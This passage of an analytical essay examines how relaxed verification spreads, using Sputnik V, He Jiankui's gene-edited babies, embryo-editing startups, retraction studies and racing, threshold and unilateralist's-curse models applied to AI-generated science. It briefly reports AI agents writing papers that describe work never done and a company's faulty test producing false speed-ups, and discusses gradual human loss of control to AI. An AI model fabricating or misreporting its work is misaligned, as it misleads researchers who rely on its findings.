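Seventy-four countries approved Sputnik V anyway, but South Africa did not. Its regulator, SAHPRA (2021), was worried that one of the two modified cold viruses that carry the vaccine might raise the risk of HIV infection, because trials of an HIV vaccine built on the same kind of virus had found more infections among vaccinated men. A small increase in that risk could matter more in a country with a lot of HIV than in Moscow.

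### Did Russia lose the public's trust?

In February 2021, the month of the Lancet paper, the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that 62% of Russians did not want Sputnik V. Vlassov reports that in some groups 70% to 80% were unsure or did not plan to have a Covid vaccine. By early 2022 only about half the population was fully vaccinated, although Russia had been the first country to announce a vaccine.

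Russians were reluctant to be vaccinated even before their government registered a vaccine early. Lazarus and colleagues surveyed 19 countries in June 2020, two months before Putin announced the registration, and found that Russians were the least willing to take a vaccine, at under 55%. The Chinese were the most willing, at almost 90%, although China also relaxed verification. The early registration may have made Russian distrust worse, but these surveys cannot show by how much.

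Abroad, people seem to have cared at least as much about the supply of Sputnik V as about the evidence for it. Governments and patients who had accepted the thin evidence wanted the vaccine less when deliveries were late. In the Philippines, the head of the vaccination centre said that enthusiasm was high at first and fell after second doses arrived late. Guatemala halved its order from 16 million doses to 8 million because of delays.

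In the United States, trust fell even though no vaccine was released early, possibly because people suspected that politicians would rush one. The Pew Research Center found that 72% of adults would probably or definitely take a vaccine in May 2020, but only 51% in September. By late November, after the FDA had published its rule and Pfizer and Moderna had reported their results, the share had risen to 60%.

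### Who followed Russia?

China had approved both its military and civilian programmes before Russia approved its vaccine on 11 August, so Russia's approval cannot have prompted them. Russia might have been responding to China, whose military approval was public by the end of June, but there is no good evidence either way.

Russia most clearly followed its own precedent when it registered two more vaccines, EpiVacCorona and CoviVac, after limited trials. The government had already accepted one vaccine on thin evidence, so it had little reason to make the next developers wait.

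India acted almost five months later and with a much larger trial under way. It authorised Sputnik V only in April 2021, after a trial on Indian volunteers, so it did not simply adopt Russian standards. Belarus and Argentina authorised Sputnik V in December 2020, before the Lancet paper, and were in a sense following Russia. They also needed vaccines when richer countries had bought most of the Western supply.

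The companies made their pledge to reassure Americans that they would not seek premature approval under pressure from the Trump administration, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*. The pledge came four weeks after Putin's announcement but does not mention Russia. Sputnik V may have made the danger of premature approval easier to imagine, but the companies were more immediately worried about political pressure at home.

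The pandemic made time more valuable to everybody, which helps to explain why even the FDA accepted less follow-up than usual, but not why governments acted so differently from each other. The number of deaths did not decide who released a vaccine first. China did, although it had very few infections by the summer of 2020, while the United States waited for phase 3 results despite having more recorded deaths than any other country.

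### Why the companies bound themselves

Fear of lawsuits cannot have been the main reason. In March 2020 the US government used a 2005 law to protect makers of Covid treatments and vaccines from almost all injury claims, except in cases of wilful misconduct, so the companies would have paid very little in American courts if a vaccine had harmed people. They would still have borne part of the loss from a bad vaccine in other ways.

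A joint promise made sense partly because the nine companies shared a reputation. An injury from one vaccine may lead the patient to blame its manufacturer, but it may also frighten parents into refusing every vaccine. In slides from October 2020, the FDA warned that problems with a Covid vaccine could damage confidence in vaccines in general. Together, the nine companies had developed more than 70 vaccines, so several had large existing businesses to protect, and a mistake by any company could hurt the others.

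The nine companies also had to persuade a sceptical public. Early approval would gain a company little if half the population refused its vaccine. A scandal at one company could also have put customers off all nine, whereas in ordinary competition a firm might profit from a rival's scandal.

Finally, the companies needed the FDA, for this vaccine and for their other products. The agency had made clear in June that it expected large trials, so the pledge mostly committed them to what the agency already wanted. The pledge was useful as a defence against the White House, because if the government had pressed the FDA to authorise a vaccine before the election, it would have needed a company willing to apply, and nine of the most likely applicants had publicly refused. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020) describes continued industry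 support for strict rules in October. Clear rules also assured each company that its rivals would have to wait as long as it did.

### Why a state can relax more easily

The Russian state developed, invested in and approved the vaccine. Gamaleya belonged to the health ministry, which also registered the vaccine, and the state investment fund paid for part of the phase 3 trial. A government decree of April 2020 had created a faster approval route for emergencies, a change Pfizer could not have made to the American rules.

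A state can also decide what it owes to people it harms. China drew up consent forms and compensation plans for its emergency programme, according to CGTN's *China approves emergency usage of COVID-19 vaccines, official says* (2020). Such compensation may be generous, but the government sets the amount, and a claimant who thinks it too low may have no independent court to turn to. Democracies do something similar for their suppliers, as the United States did with its immunity law.

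A state also gains prestige on the day it announces a vaccine. Vlassov compares the vaccine race with the space race, in which the first satellite won the Soviet Union admirers around the world. Russia's vaccine made headlines in August 2020, and later doubts about its data drew less attention. The state has not treated the episode as a failure. In November 2026 Putin made Alexander Gintsburg, who ran Gamaleya from 1999 to 2025, a Hero of Labour, according to Kommersant's *Научному руководителю Центра Гамалеи присвоено звание Героя Труда* (2026).

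The US president wanted a vaccine before an election, but American officials could publish a rule their own government disliked, and companies could refuse to apply for early approval. Russian critics could write open letters but could not stop the registration. States are therefore more likely to relax verification where the regulator cannot refuse the government, as in the extreme case of a military that approves its own vaccine.

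### Vaccines that worked anyway

Sputnik V probably protected people. Hungary used it alongside Western vaccines in 2021, and researchers there found that it prevented infections about as well as Pfizer's. Their figures did not depend on Gamaleya's data, but they are less reliable than a good trial's because people were not randomly assigned to vaccines. Covaxin eventually showed 77.8% efficacy in its trial. CanSino's single dose was only 57.5% effective, so Chinese soldiers who took it in 2020 may have thought they were safer than they were.

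The decisions to approve early should be judged on what was known at the time, not on these results. In August 2020 that was an immune response in a few dozen healthy adults. If ten governments each released a different vaccine before its final trial and seven of the vaccines worked, seven governments could claim foresight even though all ten had taken the same gamble. People in the other three countries would have risked side effects for no benefit.

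Releasing a vaccine before final trials can be reasonable if it saves enough lives before those trials finish. A nurse on a Covid ward in the summer of 2020 might sensibly have accepted an unproven vaccine. But Russia's early approval gave the public very little extra time. Russia registered Sputnik V in August and did not begin mass vaccination in Moscow until 5 December, three days before Britain gave its first Pfizer doses outside a trial.

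## A defector who was punished: the gene-edited babies of 2018

The head of the institute behind Sputnik V received a state honour, but He Jiankui, who also used a new technology on people before anyone had shown it to be safe, went to prison. In November 2018 He, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the DNA of twin girls when they were embryos. Another couple had a third edited child in 2019. The three children could pass these changes on to their own children.

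AI played no part in this, but He Jiankui acted on an untested scientific claim that the edits would protect children from HIV without harming them. The eight years since also provide evidence of how others responded.

### The checks He skipped

CRISPR cuts DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters of genetic code, which can disable a gene. He Jiankui targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Some people inherit a version called delta 32, which lacks 32 letters, and those with two copies are highly resistant to the most common forms of HIV.

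He recruited couples in which the man had HIV. The clinic had washed the sperm, a standard and effective precaution, so the twins did not need the edit to avoid catching the virus from their father. The edit could protect them only from infection later in life, so He exposed healthy embryos to an unknown risk for a small benefit. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Another profile of the CRISPR-babies guy*, a campaign group's summary of a New Yorker article, reports that six women received edited embryos.

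MIT Technology Review's *China’s CRISPR babies* (2019) prints excerpts from He's unpublished paper, with comments from four experts. They and others found serious faults:

- He claimed to have reproduced the natural variant, but neither twin had delta 32. They had new mutations with unknown effects.
- One twin still had an unedited copy of the gene, so she would be partly resistant at best.
- The editing was uneven. Different cells in an embryo can end up with different edits, or none, which is called mosaicism. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist, saw signs of it in the team's own data and described them in MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019).
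- He reported only one unintended edit elsewhere in the genome, but the search was incomplete. The cells his team removed for testing also never became part of the twins, so the remaining cells could have had other edits.

The gene-editing scientist Fyodor Urnov points out that to be sure an embryo has no unwanted edits, a scientist would have to examine every cell, which would destroy it. No check before the pregnancy could therefore have settled whether the edits were safe. But an ordinary laboratory test could have checked the main claim. The team could have made the same edits in immune cells in a dish and then exposed them to HIV. The embryos could have stayed in the freezer meanwhile, so the test would have had little drawback except delay. He Jiankui instead deferred verification of an irreversible change, planning to test the twins' blood after birth.

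He also weakened other people's checks. He registered the trial on 8 November 2018, after the births. The hospital that had supposedly approved the project denied doing so, and a court later found that his team had forged ethics documents. China did not allow HIV-positive parents to have fertility treatment, so other men reportedly took the fathers' blood tests. Some of the doctors may not have known they were handling edited embryos.

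He Jiankui later said the twins were healthy but declined to answer more detailed questions, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025). Without independent data, nobody can say whether the edits helped the twins, harmed them or had no effect. When the authorities punished He for taking the risk, nobody knew how it had turned out.

### Why He took the risk

Greely (2019), a law professor at Stanford, describes the experiment as a bet that He Jiankui seemed to have lost, since he became an outcast rather than a hero. The bet was not absurd, because Robert Edwards had faced fierce criticism over in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which produced its first baby in 1978, and still won a Nobel Prize for it in 2010. A scientist who expected the same treatment might think that he would still be credited as the first after the condemnation had passed.

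He also had commercial reasons. He had his own companies, and he and John Zhang, who runs a large fertility clinic in New York, were reportedly planning a medical tourism business for gene-edited babies. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, he had early support from Chinese officials and encouragement from eminent scientists, though he sometimes misled the experts he consulted.

No rival is known to have been close to a birth, so He would probably still have been first if he had spent a few months on laboratory tests. But he could not be sure, because any rival would also have worked in secret. Secrecy also protected the project, because his university or the government could have stopped it if he had announced it in advance.

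Most of the medical risk fell on the children. The team's consent form disclaimed responsibility for unintended edits. In terms of the earlier rule, He Jiankui bore little of the loss from a bad edit and gained a lot from being first, but he underestimated how other people would punish him.

### Prison and new rules

More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work within days, and the university dismissed He in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues and found that all three had acted for fame and profit. Nature and JAMA rejected the paper, largely on ethical grounds, according to the Progress Educational Trust.

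China also made it a specific crime, from March 2021, to implant an edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The next scientist who tries this in China would therefore know the likely penalty much better than He Jiankui did.

International bodies had less power. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, Lander, Baylis and colleagues (2019) proposed that governments forbid births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The 18 signatories included two of CRISPR's pioneers, but no binding international moratorium followed. In July 2019 the head of WHO asked regulators everywhere not to allow further work of this kind for the time being. WHO's 2021 recommendations included a global registry of gene-editing research and a way to report unsafe or unregistered work. Both would make secret work harder, but WHO cannot punish anyone who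 ignores them.

Some critics thought that these responses conceded too much. Project Syndicate's *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* argues that the old consensus against heritable editing had collapsed, and that experts were now mostly planning how to proceed. Many of the scientists who condemned He Jiankui objected that he had acted too soon and too carelessly, so someone who promised to be careful could still hope for their approval.

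### Denis Rebrikov asks for permission

In June 2019, seven months after He's announcement, the Russian molecular biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to produce gene-edited babies too. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The key to ethical human germline editing is ‘slow science’* (2019) cites him as proof that some scientists would rush ahead whatever the public thought.

Rebrikov had better medical reasons than He Jiankui. Rebrikov first proposed to edit CCR5 in the embryos of women whose HIV did not respond well to drugs, and who were therefore more likely to infect their children. He then turned to couples who were both deaf because of the same faulty gene. All their children would inherit the condition, so the couples could not avoid it by choosing an unaffected embryo. By October 2019 he was editing donated eggs to look for unintended changes.

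No births are known to have resulted. Rebrikov had said he would not implant an embryo without official approval, and that autumn the health ministry announced that clinical use would be premature, in line with WHO's position. At least one of the deaf couples also had doubts.

The same ministry registered Sputnik V ten months later based on two tiny trials, so it was not an especially cautious regulator. But inherited deafness was not an emergency, and He Jiankui's disgrace had probably removed most of the prestige from coming second. Unlike He, Rebrikov also announced his plan in advance, which gave the ministry a chance to refuse.

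### The startups of 2025 and 2026

Undark (2026) names three US startups that had considered using edited embryos in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Two have closed.

Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reports that Bootstrap Bio was looking for investors by June 2025 and wanted to prevent disease or enhance desirable traits. It stopped operating late that year. Manhattan Genomics started in August 2025 as the Manhattan Project, named after the atomic bomb programme. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another* reports that it hoped to turn embryo editing into a trillion-dollar business. Its co-founder Cathy Tie had recently announced her apparent marriage to He Jiankui and their separation. The company shut down in March 2026. A WIRED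 article, partly reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, attributes both closures to money problems and internal conflict.

Tie launched a company, Origin Genomics, the same month, and promised to work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. However, Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie hopes to get around this with state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to treatments that the FDA has not approved. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its method on cells in September.

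Preventive is better funded, having raised $30 million. Sharma's *This startup wants to edit embryos* names OpenAI's Sam Altman and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong among its backers. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it aims to find out whether the newest editing methods "can be used safely and responsibly", according to KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. Executives had reportedly said in private that they had found a couple interested in taking part. KQED reports that Harrington called this inaccurate and said Preventive would not bring a baby to term until enough preclinical research had shown the method to be safe. He did not say how much research would be enough. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that the company has looked at countries where embryo editing is legal, possibly including the United Arab Emirates. US law would not stop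 the company there, so its promise to wait would matter much more.

*The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) described both Preventive and Origin as active in May. Neither is known to have started a pregnancy.

The technology has improved too. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported using base editing on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* explains that this method avoids the chromosome damage that conventional CRISPR causes by cutting both strands of DNA. But researchers still cannot examine every cell of an embryo without destroying it. The Hastings Center's *Off Target* criticises the team for releasing the study before peer review, because the wide press coverage might make the method look safer than it is.

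### Did the punishment end the practice?

He Jiankui's punishment seems to have delayed further attempts. There have been no known births from edited embryos since 2019, and some scientists still seem afraid to support embryo editing openly. In a 2026 article, partly reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Boston journalist reported hearing from scientists who favour it. Most would not say so publicly, and the journalist thought that they had He's fate in mind.

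Other factors help explain the lack of births. Many countries forbid the practice, and few couples at risk of passing on a disease need editing, because most can already have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Someone may also have tried in secret.

Interest in making gene-edited babies returned within seven years, backed by rich investors. At a Hastings Center debate on editing human life in April 2026, both Tie and the Harvard bioethicist Glenn Cohen argued in favour, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*. Opponents also regard the matter as unsettled. In June, Knoepfler (2026) called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*. In October, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson argued in JAMA for standards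 with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

The punishment mainly changed how people pursue gene-edited babies. He Jiankui worked in secret and tested afterwards, whereas his successors announce their companies and say they will test first. This is a gain for verification, but none of them has yet had to choose whether to keep that promise when a rival was ahead.

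The scandal also did little damage to the reputation of other gene editing. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR medicine in late 2023, for blood disorders including sickle cell disease. Doctors could easily explain how it differed from what He had done. The medicine edits a patient's own blood cells, so the change does not pass to children, and its makers had tested it in trials.

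He Jiankui's prison sentence did not stop all reckless work in China. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) reports that a girl died in 2025 after an experimental gene therapy for a condition that did not threaten her life. The trial treated a patient, not an embryo, so the taboo He had strengthened did not cover it.

### How far a retraction spreads

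No journal published He's paper on the twins, so none could retract it. But economists have used retractions of other papers to measure how far the discredit from one piece of bad science usually spreads. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2015) studied more than 1,100 retracted papers, mostly in biomedicine. For each one, they used PubMed, a database of medical research, to find papers on closely related subjects that had appeared before the retraction. The retraction could not have changed what was in those papers, so any later fall in their citations had to come from how other scientists treated them.

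Citations also fall as papers age, so Azoulay and colleagues compared the related papers with papers of similar age, from the same journals, that had no link to a retraction. After the retraction, citations to the related papers fell by between 5% and 10% relative to the comparison group, and did not recover. A paper that would have received 20 citations a year lost one or two, although its authors had done nothing wrong. Fewer new papers then appeared in the affected fields, and funding fell too.

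The fall was larger when a paper was retracted for fraud or misconduct than when it was retracted for an honest mistake. Scientists may have concluded that a field with a fraudulent paper had weaker foundations than they had thought, or they may have worried that working in it would hurt their reputations. Azoulay and colleagues found more support for the second explanation but could not rule out the first. Part of their evidence was that university scientists, who depend more on their standing among colleagues, reacted more strongly than company scientists did.

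Admitting a mistake also seems to protect the people who made it. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) found that scientists usually lost citations to their earlier work after a retraction, but not if they had reported the error themselves. Scientists who report their own errors may be more careful to begin with, which may explain some of the difference.

A loss of 5% to 10% harms innocent colleagues, but it would not close a field. However, most retractions get little attention outside their own field, so these results are weak evidence of what would follow a failure that kills people or dominates the news.

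### One firm, one model or all AI-generated science

Azoulay and colleagues measured how discredit spreads among papers on the same subject. AI-generated findings in chemistry, medicine and mathematics may come from the same model, so a failure in one field could discredit findings in the others.

People can blame one firm if they can quickly see what it did wrong and that other firms don't do the same. Sakana's false speed-ups are the clearest case, because the fault was in the company's own test and nobody had reason to doubt a rival's program that had passed a better test.

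Suppose instead that a widely used model misreads a certain kind of genetic data. Every laboratory that relied on it could have made the same error, including those that repeated each other's analyses with the same model. Careful laboratories would have to recheck their work along with careless ones. If researchers had recorded which model and version they used, they could identify the affected results. Otherwise, it would be reasonable to distrust many more findings.

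Harm is most likely to discredit all AI-generated science when it is serious and nobody can explain the cause. A patient who hears that an AI-designed treatment has killed people will probably not ask which company's model designed it. The vaccine makers who made their joint pledge in 2020 faced a similar danger.

Readers may also treat some AI errors as misconduct. Many of the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown* described work that the agent had never completed, which would be fabrication if a human scientist did it. If the public reacts to such papers as scientists react to fraud, trust could fall further than it would after an ordinary mistake.

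A scandal would damage trust in machine-checked proofs least, because mathematicians do not need to trust the model or the company that produced them. Biologists and doctors more often have to take someone else's word that a finding is sound, so a scandal could do the most damage in their fields, where people also have the strongest reasons to skip verification.

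## Whether others follow or turn away

An actor that relaxes verification may fail and discourage its rivals from doing the same, or it may pull ahead and give them a reason to copy it. Several simple models, none built for AI-generated science, describe how this could go, and the cases so far give a rough test of each.

### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and suggests that the model also fits other races with a large prize for coming first. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety, wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. In science, s can represent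 how thoroughly a team verifies its findings, and a disaster can represent acting on a false finding.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth s × e. But a team that would have won anyway, as each of the n teams does 1/n of the time, now has an extra chance ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

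s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Crowded races are dangerous because a team with many rivals will probably lose, in which case its own carelessness does no harm. Cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

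| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge usually makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or a leader that knows a rival is close behind, has a reason to take fewer precautions. Extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Knowing every team's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own when both μ and e are low.

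A high μ means a team gains little by cutting precautions. The AI companies' behavior fits this fairly well. OpenAI checked its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, which was quick, while Anthropic announced its DNA pattern without waiting for slow experiments. Faster checks should therefore make a race safer even if the teams are just as hostile. The structural biologists fit too, since those who heard about a rival planned to submit six months earlier.

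The vaccine makers do not fit the model. Nine competing companies followed each other's progress closely and still promised to wait for phase 3 results. The model has no regulator, whereas the FDA had already told every company roughly how much checking it would require. The first vaccine also did not take the whole market, because governments needed more doses than any one company could make. Tristan Buckmaster is another exception. During a race with OpenAI, he held back a result that Lean had not finished checking.

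In one respect, the model understates the temptation to cut precautions. Its teams cut them even though every team suffers fully from a disaster, whereas others often bear much of the loss when a scientist or company publishes a false finding. But scientific races repeat, so a team caught out in one starts the next with a worse reputation.

### Thresholds

In the racing model, all teams choose at once, so the model cannot show whether one team's defection would lead the others to defect. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices such as joining a riot or a strike, where the risk to each person depends on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will.

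Suppose five laboratories would relax verification once 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others, respectively, have done so. The first relaxes unprompted, which prompts the second, and so on until all five have relaxed. If the second laboratory were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, only the first would relax, because none of the rest would be willing to go second.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99. Changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 shrinks the riot from 100 people to one. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as good citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

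More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have acted by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. The result can depend on very small differences. If thresholds in a crowd of 100 follow a normal distribution with an average of 25, the equation gives about four rioters when the standard deviation is 12 and 100 when it is 13. A survey of how scientists feel about unchecked AI findings on average would therefore say little about whether the practice will spread.

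A lack of followers also doesn't necessarily mean that everyone else has firm principles. No births from edited embryos are known to have occurred since 2019, but this may only mean that nobody wants to be second.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. In the more cautious group of five laboratories, if any one of the four holdouts relaxes verification by accident, two have relaxed and the other three follow. Such accidents happen, as when Sakana trusted a test that no longer worked.

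In the basic threshold model, actors can't change their minds after joining, but real actors do. Sakana apologised and revised its paper, and OpenAI brought in outside experts three weeks after its October release. A public failure could also raise other actors' thresholds. If each of the four remaining laboratories in the original group needed to see one more defector than before, none would follow the first.

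Whether others follow then depends largely on when the failure comes to light. If each laboratory follows three months after the one before, all five will have relaxed verification within a year. A failure discovered in the first month would probably stop the others from following, but by the eighteenth month all five would have changed their procedures and perhaps dismissed the people who did the checking.

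The cases offer little evidence of a full cascade. The closest example is the structural biologists' custom of not working on each other's proteins, which collapsed as each laboratory that ignored it gave the others less reason to respect it. Granovetter's model also includes only the influence of other people's actions, but an organisation's own precedent may matter just as much, as it did for Russia's later vaccines.

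### Why the first to relax may be the most mistaken

When any of several actors can take a step alone, the one that takes it tends to be the one that overrates it most. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Their examples include Thomas Austin, who released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

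In their model, each of N actors estimates the value of a step, V, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead by mistake is

1 − F(−V)^N

where F gives the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount. With V = −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time, but at least one of five does so 58% of the time. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. The average of the five estimates would usually be a good guide, but the most favourable one decides.

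The same thing can happen with estimates of an AI system's error rate. Suppose that 10% of its findings are false, and five laboratories estimate this rate independently. Their estimates are right on average and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.163 standard deviations below the true value:

10 − 1.163 × 4 ≈ 5.3%

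Suppose also that checking is worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 6%, so all five laboratories should check. Each has only a 16% chance of estimating the rate at below 6%, but the chance that at least one does is again 58%.

A laboratory that estimates the error rate at 5.3% and acts on 20 findings will think it has about a one in three chance that all of them are true, when the real chance is about one in eight. Laboratories are more likely to stop checking in fields where somebody has badly underestimated the danger, so early attempts will include more failures than the people making them expect. The first laboratory to stop checking will probably also have set aside too little money and time to deal with errors.

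The calculation assumes the estimates are independent. If all five laboratories rely on the same benchmark, their errors will be similar and the lowest estimate will be closer to the rest, so a mistaken laboratory is less likely to act alone. But if the benchmark makes the AI look better than it is, all five may relax verification together.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone wants the best overall outcome. Real actors bear different shares of the loss, so the first to relax verification may have estimated the error rate correctly but expect the mistakes to harm other people.

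One remedy is for the laboratories to share their data and estimates before any of them acts. Another is for each to raise its standard, assuming that its estimate is the most favourable in the group. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead on any positive estimate, but each of four actors should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often keep the damage small. If a computer identifies a promising malaria drug but flags possible side effects, the researcher should still send it on, because later stages of testing are meant to find them. Innovators also do some good by trying ideas that most people consider worthless. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends the claim in its title. Armstrong expects the curse to matter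 most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. This fits the difference between a drug company, whose mistakes still have to get through trials, and He Jiankui, whose work faced no later check.

He Jiankui also illustrates the curse well, since he rated his edits much more highly than did the specialists who later examined them. Sputnik V fits it poorly, because Russia relaxed verification early and the vaccine worked. One success does not refute a claim about averages, but it means rivals cannot count on the first defector to fail.

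### The cases compared

| Case | How visible was it? | How soon could errors show? | Who bore the harm or risk? | Did rivals lose by waiting? | What did others do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed protein structures | Quality scores public, skipped work hidden | At deposit, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average | Other laboratories and funders | Yes, credit for being first | Many rushed too |
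| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Fully, with a warning | A day for the first errors, longer for the rest | Mathematicians who relied on false proofs | Possibly, priority on open problems | No similar release is known |
| Sakana's speed-ups | Programs public, faulty test unnoticed | Days | Users, and Sakana's reputation | Very little | Exposed the error and proposed better tests |
| Pentagon waiver board | Power public, waivers not | Possibly only in combat | Troops and civilians | Unknown | Unknown |
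| Early Covid-19 vaccines in China and Russia | Russia's announced, China's civilian programme hidden for a month | Months | People who took them | Some prestige, few sales | Nine companies pledged to wait, and India later approved a vaccine early |
| Gene-edited babies | Hidden until after the births | Possibly years | The children | No | Condemned it, and China made it a specific crime |

Rivals have the most reason to follow when waiting means losing something they cannot recover, and when errors take a long time to appear. Both were true of the protein structures, whereas Sakana's competitors had no reason to copy a speed-up that disappeared within days.

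Secrecy makes the outcome harder to predict. An AI company's rivals can see that it is releasing better models faster, but not whether it has stopped checking some of its internal findings. They may assume it has and relax their own checks, even if the company has actually found a better method. In threshold models, actors respond to what they believe others are doing, so a cascade could begin even if no one had relaxed verification first. The American and Chinese militaries seem especially vulnerable to this kind of mistake.

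Rivals most reliably maintain their verification standards when someone they cannot avoid sets a minimum for all of them. The FDA did this for vaccines, and a patient buyer with enough money can do it for a startup, as Takeda did for Nimbus. A shared reputation also helps, as it did with the nine vaccine makers.

A whole practice becomes discredited when people can see serious harm and believe it could happen again elsewhere. Safety fears about nuclear power, for example, led to a backlash in many countries that held the industry back even where plants had run without accidents. Most failures have smaller effects, like the modest loss of citations in a field after a retraction.

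Several cases don't fit these conditions. China relaxed its vaccine checks when it had few infections and little to lose by waiting, and India approved Covaxin on the same day as a vaccine with published efficacy results. Pressure to keep up explains neither decision well. Sakana's failure was public and embarrassing, yet investors later more than doubled the company's valuation. He Jiankui went to prison before anyone knew whether he had harmed the children, so a defector can lose its reputation for breaking a rule even if its finding might be right.

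### Does competition overcome institutions?

These cases bear on a larger disagreement about how AI will change society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system trying to take it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. As AI becomes better and cheaper at these jobs, competition pushes organisations to hand it more decisions. Companies that keep strict human oversight, and countries that rely on people for defence or regulation, fall behind those that give AI more power.

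Kulveit and colleagues mention research only in passing, but their argument clearly implies that laboratories that have a person check every finding would lose grants, customers and staff to those that do not, until few of them were left. Regulation would not protect them for long, because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to change the rules, and governments would worry about falling behind other countries. People would also stop training for work that they expected AI to take over. By the time researchers discovered that their field needed more human checking, it might have too few people able to do it.

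But this prediction is about people, and removing them does not always relax verification. A mathematician who replaces a human referee with Lean has less human oversight but a stronger check. An automated laboratory that repeats every experiment three times could also be more careful than a tired graduate student. People could therefore lose much of their influence over science while its findings became more reliable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. This assumption has held up well so far.

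The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change where mistakes have serious consequences. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as in steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation. This happened because companies could leave the cost of accidents to other people, and it ended once regulation made the companies pay.

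Narayanan and Kapoor's best modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious, while Cruise expanded more aggressively and Uber's unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. Waymo became the leader. Cruise lost its licence and then announced it would close, and Uber had to sell its unit. The more careful company won because crashes are easy to see and to blame on a manufacturer, and because officials could take away a licence. So few companies can't prove that safety caused success, but Cruise's loss of its licence is fairly good evidence that safety mattered in its case.

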